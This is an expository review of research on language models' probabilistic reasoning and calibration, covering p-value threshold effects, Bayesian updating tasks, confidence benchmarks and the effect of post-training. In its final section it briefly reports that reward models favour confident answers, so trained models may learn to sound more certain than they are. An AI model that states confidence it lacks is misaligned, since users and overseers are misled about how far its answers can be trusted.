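Only the p-value changed between versions of a question. The researchers used ten values between 0.01 and 0.27, including values just below and just above 0.05 and 0.10, a looser cutoff that some researchers use. They ran every combination of model, wording and p-value 100 times, in August and September 2024. They later added o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each model favored drug A.

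| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.101 | Decision, p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 63 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
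| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75 | 23 | 7 | 71 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

On the prediction question, the original twelve models chose drug A in 1,175 of 1,200 answers at p = 0.049 and in 351 at p = 0.051. Nearly all the other answers were that nobody can tell. On the decision question, the models chose drug A 1,151 and 694 times, and almost all the other answers were "no difference". The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo show how much the answer options matter. At p = 0.051, these two models almost never said recovery was more likely with drug A, yet they recommended it every time.

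The description question should have been the easiest, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5 whatever the p-value. When each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", most models answered correctly on both sides of 0.05. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, which fell from 100 correct answers to 41. Without those words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 100 to 0 and Claude 3 Opus from 100 to 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have read the shorter options as claims about patients in general, since it made no mistakes at the main p-values when the longer wording ruled that out. In the published counts, ten of the twelve models gave at least 94 correct answers at p = 0.051 under both wordings, although Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from McShane's business school, describes a drop at 0.05 on this question as if it were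 general.

McShane and Gal had put the same questions to people in 2016 and 2017. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields were much more likely to answer correctly when p was below 0.05, and so were statisticians, to a somewhat lesser degree. Researchers also favored drug A more often when the question asked for a decision than when it asked for a prediction, and the models' totals show the same pattern. But the words about "this particular study" had made little difference to researchers, so the models did not simply reproduce the human results.

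### Why statistical advice did not help

McShane and colleagues expected a warning in the prompt to reduce the jump. They reran the questions with six principles from a 2016 American Statistical Association statement, and again with just the third, which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

On the prediction question at p = 0.051, the twelve models' total for drug A fell from 351 to 63 with all six principles, and to 150 with the third alone. At p = 0.049 it also fell, from 1,175 to 1,041 and 875 respectively. Given the third principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing drug A even at p = 0.01. The advice seems to have made the models rely less on the trial overall. That is defensible, because the sixth principle is that a p-value by itself is a poor measure of evidence, and "nobody can tell" was one of the options. The decision question had no such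 option, and the advice barely changed the answers there. The total at p = 0.051 was 694 without the advice, and 693 and 692 with it.

The newest model, o3-mini, responded a little better. With the third principle, it chose drug A in 37 runs, up from none, on the prediction question at p = 0.051. On the longer version of the description question at p = 0.101, its correct answers rose from 15 to 72.

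### Which of these answers are mistakes

On the prediction and decision questions, McShane and colleagues count drug A as correct at every p-value. They start from a flat prior, which treats every size of difference between the drugs as equally plausible before the trial. With a two-sided p-value and a trial that favors drug A, that gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = 1 - \frac{p}{2},$$

or 0.9755 at p = 0.049 and 0.9745 at p = 0.051. Even at p = 0.26 the probability is 0.87.

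A skeptic could use a different prior, such as a bell curve centered on no difference, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the observed difference. The probability that A is better is then $\Phi(z/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and $z$ is the observed difference divided by its standard error (1.97 at p = 0.049 and 1.95 at p = 0.051). A stronger skeptic could put half the prior probability on the drugs being exactly equal and spread the other half over the same bell curve. This multiplies the probability that A is better by $K/(1+K)$, where $K = e^{z^2/4}/\sqrt{2}$.

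| Starting assumption | Probability that A is better, p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| Every size of difference equally plausible | 97.55% | 97.45% |
| Large differences implausible | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Even odds that the drugs are exactly equal | 59.7% | 59.3% |

So the prior greatly affects how confident one should be in drug A, but none of these priors justifies a jump between the two columns. Drug A is also the better choice in every row. Even for the stronger skeptic, drug B has only about a 5% chance of being better, and prescribing A loses nothing if the drugs are equally effective and have the same price and side effects. "No difference" is therefore bad advice on the decision question. The prediction question is more debatable because "more likely to recover" might refer to a reader's best estimate, which favors A, or to the drugs' true recovery rates, which the trial does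 not settle.

The jump alone does not prove that a model lacks a graded judgment, because anyone who must choose between "more likely" and "nobody can tell" has to switch at some point. A rule that requires 97.5% certainty under the flat prior would switch at exactly p = 0.05, but the questions don't require that much certainty. The defense of dichotomous claims in science doesn't justify a switch there either, because nobody in the prompt had fixed a cutoff in advance.

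Drug A counts as correct at every p-value, so a model could also get a perfect score by ignoring the p-value. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, had a perfect score in the table, but when the prompt included the six principles, its count on the prediction question fell from 100 at p = 0.049 to 0 at p = 0.051. Its perfect score therefore probably did not come from understanding p-values.

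The researchers never asked the models for a probability, so the experiment doesn't show where the degree of support was lost. If asked, GPT-4 might have given drug A a probability of 97% on both sides of the threshold. All thirteen models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. McShane speculates in Kellogg Insight that newer models may do no better, because they imitate human writing more closely, but there is little evidence for this. o3-mini did worse than most older OpenAI models on the description question, but it was one small model, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics and statistics.

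### Ratings of everyday inferences

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) removes the forced choice by asking for a number. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 questions made from 105 situations in an older test of common sense, each with two possible effects. For example, given a drought in the region, how likely is it that the crops perished, and how likely is it that the water became contaminated? Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each effect from 0 to 100.

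Eight reasoning models, mostly from 2025, answered every question 30 times with the same written guide to the scale that people saw. The models included Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between, while the models' ratings clustered at the two ends. Even GPT-5, the least extreme model, seldom gave a value in the very middle.

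The models' typical ratings were close to people's when people found an effect very likely or very unlikely, and differed most when people's ratings fell in between. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this, because a new group of people who rated 30 of the questions gave almost the same averages (a rank correlation of 0.98). On those 30 questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high never changed a model's median rating by a statistically significant amount.

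Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' reasoning traces and found discussion of alternative outcomes in 90. One trace, about a flat bicycle tire, included the possibility that the rider would replace the tire or take the bike to a shop instead of pumping it up. Despite these reasons for doubt, the models' final numbers were seldom near the middle.

However, nobody knows the true probability that crops perish after "a drought", so ProbCOPA can show that models diverge from people but not that the models are wrong. People may also choose 50 when they mean "no idea". Kamath and colleagues found that people disagreed widely on every question with a middling median rating. A model that avoids the middle could be polarized, or it could have better grounds for an opinion than a person who has no idea, and only data on actual outcomes could show which.

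The models' answers also varied less than people's. On every question, Gemini 3's 30 ratings had less spread than the human ratings. Raising the temperature did not produce human levels of variation before some models began to write endless random text, and giving each run a different persona had little effect. This lack of variation is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a population with a model. It matters less for a model used as a single adviser, because the human spread comes from different people, and one person who answered the same question 30 times would probably also vary less than a group does.

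In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the same number in all 30 runs and rarely showed any reasoning. The researchers left the model out of the main comparison because they could not tell whether it had reasoned.

An earlier study, *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025), varied the support for a statement more systematically, using 144 "if A, then B" statements set in twelve short stories. In one story, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The condition in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" supports the outcome. In other versions, the condition counts against the outcome or is irrelevant to it, such as Nicole knowing what a computer is.

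Four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, all long superseded, rated the statements from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose with the probability of B given A, but by very different amounts. Other things equal, a 10-point rise in that probability raised the rating by 6.5 points for Llama 70B and by 2.1 for Qwen 72B. The models' ratings also clustered on a few values, while human ratings of the same statements were spread more continuously.

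Many of Llama 70B's individual ratings were very high or very low, but its mean rating for supported statements was about 54, lower than the human mean of 69. A test that reported only mean ratings would miss this polarization and could make the model look cautious.

### Problems with a known posterior

Some problems do have a known correct probability. Suppose cage A holds two red balls for every blue one, and cage B holds equal numbers. A die picks cage A with probability 1/3, and someone draws six balls from the chosen cage, putting each one back. If four are red, Bayes' rule gives odds for cage A of

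$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{(2/3)^4 (1/3)^2}{(1/2)^6} \approx 0.70,$$

which is a probability of 41%. If five are red, it is 58%. The best guess changes from B to A with one more red ball, although the probability rises by only 17 points. A jump in the verdict is correct here, and a jump from near 0% to near 100% in the stated probability would not be.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of ChatGPT on problems of this kind with people from older laboratory experiments. It measured efficiency, which is the chance of picking the right cage divided by the best achievable chance. People scored above 96%. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in one experiment and 21.9% less in a harder one, GPT-4 roughly matched them, and GPT-4o did slightly better. In a limited test, the reasoning model o1 came close to 100%. Errors in the written answers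 may explain the differences between the GPT models. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, GPT-4 used the right rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o mostly got both right.

By early 2025, models could apply Bayes' rule when the prompt contained every number they needed. But efficiency depends only on which cage a model chooses, so a model that was certain of cage A when that cage's probability was only 58% would not score lower. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) addresses this for a similar game by modeling how an agent accumulates evidence separately from how it turns the resulting belief into a choice. An agent can choose almost at random despite having accurate beliefs, or choose well despite having distorted ones.

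A stated probability also leaves out how much evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes how an ideal observer should take the amount of evidence into account. If the observer starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads, then after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Six heads in 10 tosses gives 58%, and 600 in 1,000 gives 60%. Ten tails in a row should then lower the first figure to 32% but the second only to 59%. If a model passes on "about 60%" without the counts, the next reader can't update correctly.

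Sometimes a sudden change of mind is right. Suppose a source states that the coin lands heads with probability $s$, and the observer thinks the source is right with probability $r$. If the source is wrong, every rate is equally plausible. After $k$ heads in $m$ tosses, the probability that the source is right becomes

$$\rho = \frac{r\,s^k(1-s)^{m-k}}{r\,s^k(1-s)^{m-k} + (1-r)\,\mathrm{B}(k+1,\,m-k+1)},$$

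where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. With $s = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, eight heads in ten tosses raise $\rho$ to 97%, but three heads lower it to 7%. An experiment that treats every abrupt shift as a fault would penalize a model for dropping a source that the data had discredited.

Other studies compare a model's conclusion with its own inputs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a repeat of a 2019 psychology experiment with GPT-4o and a version of Claude. In one part, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the models considered the evidence impossible under one of the hypotheses. About 75% of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89% of Claude's were 95% or higher. Near-certainty follows correctly from an infinite ratio, so a consistency check would find little wrong. If the evidence was only unlikely under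 that hypothesis, the error came earlier, when the model rounded a small probability to zero.

The same caution applies to Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), who found that GPT-5 reasoned about probabilities more coherently than untrained people. Coherence rules out some errors, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but a coherent set of probabilities can still be far too extreme. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, but all the models deviated from those answers even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

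### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Real evidence rarely comes with known likelihoods. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. The model received up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the decisive one, and gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. No single case has a known correct posterior, but researchers can check across thousands of cases whether the probabilities changed by the right amount.

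The researchers measured each change on the scale of log odds. If the probability moves from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$ when the model sees result $k$, the weight it gave to that result is

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}.$$

They then compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, among cases that had started from similar probabilities. A slope of 1 means the changes in probability were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning. At that slope, a result that moved the model from 50% to 91% justified a move to only about 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were recent but not the newest models, also overreacted, but less.

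The two frontier models could still tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models "systematically underconfident", meaning that the stated probabilities were too low, not that they were too close to 50%. Part of this may be an artifact of the dataset, which the researchers balanced so that half the hypotheses were true. The models had no way to know this unless the prompt told them. Telling them to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse. The overreaction is harder to explain this way, because the slope does not depend on where a model started.

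The models also weighted the results incorrectly. In the drug data, all of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements.

Irrelevant evidence should not change a model's confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared confidence with and without various kinds of evidence, but its results are hard to interpret. For stated confidence, the p-value for a change was 0.033 with supporting evidence and 0.059 with irrelevant evidence. For token probability, the p-values were 0.062 and 0.012, respectively. These p-values are too close together to establish that either measure responds differently to the two kinds of evidence. Using the 0.05 threshold to conclude that stated confidence responds only to supporting evidence, and token probability only to irrelevant evidence, would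 be the same mistake that McShane and colleagues were testing for.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, used a model's success rate in place of a true probability. They gave the model the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sampled ten answers for each subset and counted the correct ones. Separately, they asked the model whether it had enough information to answer, and took the probability it gave to "answer now" over "seek more" as its confidence. They tested three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and the larger Kimi K2.6.

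Some questions needed a chain of three facts, each from a different paragraph. The prompt always contained three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any that were left out, so its length did not indicate how many were relevant. When the prompt included the first two facts but not the last, untrained confidence averaged 0.71 and the success rate was 0.06. Confidence had risen with each relevant paragraph, even though the answer depended on the one still missing. Across all datasets and models, changes in untrained confidence correlated with changes in success at about 0.25 to 0.45.

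In one medical case, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has not passed his first stool. An X-ray suggests a blockage in the lower bowel but cannot show the cause. A biopsy then finds no nerve cells of a certain type, which establishes Hirschsprung disease. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 2 of 10 answers from the history alone, in 4 of 10 with the X-ray added, and in all 10 with the biopsy added. Its confidence was 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 respectively. A clinician who relied on the model's confidence before the biopsy would have had no reason to order it.

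## Stated confidence compared with outcomes

The newborn's case involves only one patient. To find out how often models are this confident in wrong answers, researchers record the models' stated confidence on thousands of questions and compare it with the share answered correctly.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Recomputing the averages from the published results for each model and question set, with every question weighted equally, gives about 81% and 72%, so the levels are uncertain, but the gap is about nine points either way.

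The gap varies greatly between question sets. The table averages the eleven models' results.

| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
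| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

On the logic, trivia, science and reading questions, accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%, but confidence ranged only from 82% to 92%, so the overall gap between the two depends on the mix of questions. Models would have appeared underconfident on a test with more science and reading questions.

The average for the logic puzzles also combines two very different groups of models. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, solved at least 95% of the 86 puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, but their average confidence was between 64% and 90%. On HaluEval, about half of the supplied answers were false, and the prompt told each model that the answer was its own. Average confidence should have been 52%. It was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted nearly every answer.

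### Life tables as an answer key

On most question sets, researchers know only whether each answer was right, so they can't say what the confidence in any single answer should have been. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to avoid this problem. The prompt gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

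US Social Security life tables supply the correct probability. They list $q_i$, the chance that a person of a given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, the chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$P(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1 - q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and the sum adds the chances of dying at each age in the range. Even the best guess usually fails with a one-year margin, which covers only three ages, whereas a 20-year margin covers 41.

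The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B reached between 53% and 55%, so the guesses were good. The models' stated confidence was much less accurate, averaging 34.2% with a one-year margin, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern too. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy measure of the chance of being right, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

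A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a forecaster gets 40% of hard questions right and 90% of easy ones, sees equal numbers of each, and can tell which kind it is facing 80% of the time. It is right on $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 90 = 50\%$ of the questions that seem hard to it and $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 40 = 80\%$ of those that seem easy. If it states 50% and 80% as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But its average confidence on the truly hard questions is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 80 = 56\%$, 16 points too high, and on the truly easy ones it is 74%, 16 points too low.

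So the hard-easy effect alone does not prove that anything is wrong with a model's confidence. But noise is a weaker explanation on LifeEval, because each question states the margin and the model doesn't have to estimate how hard the task is. The errors in the example also cancel out, whereas the models' confidence on LifeEval was seven points too high overall. Michael and colleagues likewise think regression explains only part of the overconfidence, and suggest that models also fail to allow for relevant facts they have not identified as missing.

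Because of this effect, a user who tried to correct every stated confidence by subtracting nine points would make the confidence on easy questions even less accurate.

### Chat models and reasoning models

Michael and colleagues compared five models sold as reasoning models with six chat models. On LifeEval, the two groups guessed about equally well, but their confidence differed greatly.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
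|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The fourth row is the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. The slope is 0 if a model's confidence falls by exactly as much as its chance of success, and 1 if its confidence never changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence was about 80% whether the margin was one year or twenty.

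Rounding does not explain the difference between the groups. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, gave a multiple of 5% in 99% of its answers and had an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, gave a multiple of 5% in 49% of its answers and had a higher ECE of 0.098. Rounding a good probability to the nearest 5% barely worsens its Brier score, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

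Memory of the life tables is a more serious complication. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning, and it found that about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values, as did 50% of those from o3. Knowing the tables is a legitimate way to get the probability right, but it means the comparison partly measures knowledge. The two Claude reasoning models almost never showed such use, yet their slopes were 0.18 and 0.33, compared with at least 0.60 for every chat model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning therefore seems to help even without the tables.

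Reasoning may help only when a question requires it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, and suggests that such questions need too little reasoning for the two kinds of model to differ much.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports scores for 15 models, twelve of them newer than those tested on LifeEval. It uses 200 original multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter test spatial reasoning, a quarter test precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The rest are "unknowable", such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated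 a probability that its answer was right.

The last column below gives the Brier score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. A model that is right 58% of the time would score 0.244. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% has a better expected score, $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, because they give a low probability to an answer that is probably wrong. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser, but the last column is a fairer comparison for models that are often right, because the 58% model scores worse than the guesser despite being equally well calibrated.

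| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
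| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

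By this standard, stated confidence was informative for 12 of the 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about as well by repeating one number, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by doing so. Flash-Lite's confidence was polarized, nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%. It was also one of the newest models tested, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

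Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place largely because it was right more often. Claude Opus 4.6 improved more on its own baseline, and the human volunteer improved the most. There was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that, probably because the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers had intended.

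### Confidence on medical questions

In an earlier clinical study, models' stated confidence would have given a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models assigned a percentage to each of four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

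The best models did only slightly better. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, and Llama 3 70B had the largest gap, 5.9 points. Qwen2-7B was two points more confident when it was wrong. Measuring average overconfidence would not reveal these failures of discrimination. GPT-4o was underconfident overall, with 63% confidence and 74% accuracy, but a physician could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

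All 12 models are now several generations old. ConfidenceBench, whose questions are not medical, suggests that the best models of early 2026 were much better at stating higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong.

### Results for later models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models in September 2026 on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it was most confident. Its 97 answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. But its 20 answers with confidence in the eighties were right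 only 65% of the time.

Sánchez also ran an easier quiz on reading charts, on which GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. Those figures nearly match, but its stated confidence was also about 98% on the harder test, so its calibration depended on how hard the questions were.

The gaps on the document questions may be overstated, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their answers that were marked wrong. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

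Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to pick problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state its chance for each. Excluding problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

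Part of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. The study excluded every problem the model rated below 50%, and if the model's estimates are noisy, it will have overestimated the chances of many of the problems it rated highest. The size of the gap therefore can't be applied to conjectures that someone else picks.

The ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%), and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician with limited time could use these forecasts to choose a problem, but shouldn't take the stated probabilities literally.

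### Questions that have no certain answer

Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer, so they cannot show whether a model can express uncertainty about outcomes. A model that habitually states 99% confidence will look better calibrated as its accuracy on such questions rises, even if it never learns to give a probability like 62% when the outcome is uncertain.

LifeEval avoids this problem, and so does the older census study by Cruz and colleagues, which tested 17 models in 2024. Instruction tuning pushed the token probabilities of the two answer choices towards 0 and 1. To check whether this depended on how much the model knew about a person, Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B two facts, birthplace and race, and then added two more at a time. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the tuned version still spread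 its scores too widely, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, while the base model's was never above 0.06.

The researchers then asked for a number instead of a choice: "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" They began the answer with "0." so the model had to continue with digits. For most tuned models, the number prompt improved calibration but slightly weakened the ranking.

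| Instruction-tuned model | ECE, choice | ECE, number | AUROC, choice | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o mini could evidently produce a reasonable estimate, but the multiple-choice format did not elicit it. Changing the question hardly helped Llama 3 70B. Results for base models were mixed, and some did much worse when asked for a number.

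Good average calibration can also hide errors for particular groups. With multiple-choice prompts, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income.

### What later studies found about instruction tuning

Cruz and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions, so their result might have applied only to that format. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested for the same pattern on four-option exam questions, using open models from five developers. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, with Mistral's models the main exception.

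Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early, and their token probabilities were as extreme as those of other tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, and their probabilities were more spread out. Müller and colleagues think the most likely cause is differences in the developers' training methods. But Mistral made both Magistral and the tuned models whose probabilities were not polarized, so the cause probably lies in particular training runs rather than a company's general approach.

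In the census study, the tuned Llama 3 70B was polarized but still ranked people as well as its base version did. This is a counterexample to the argument that a polarized model has lost all ability to discriminate, so that no later correction can help. It makes sense to measure a polarized model's AUROC before trying to correct it.

A tuned model normally receives questions in a chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether the template causes overconfidence. It compared the base versions of six open models with their tuned versions, both with and without the template. On exam questions, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with tuning and then to 0.22 with the template, so tuning caused most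 of the increase.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was also worse calibrated after tuning, which seems to contradict the census study, but the tasks were different. They presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their total was between about 200% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. In the census study, the model was forecasting a fact about a stranger and had no earlier answer to justify.

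Attributing an answer to a model raises the model's confidence in it. When the researchers put the same answer in the user's message instead, models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points lower on average, and 11 points lower for GPT-5.2. The question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may account for some of the difference.

### Possible causes in post-training

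These comparisons are strong evidence that post-training as a whole makes token probabilities more extreme, because each pair of models starts from the same base. They do not show which training step is responsible, since developers combine several kinds and rarely publish the details.

One possible cause of overconfidence is the reward model, a program that scores responses during training in place of a human rater. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on those scores would learn to sound confident. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters have a similar preference, but they did not test this.

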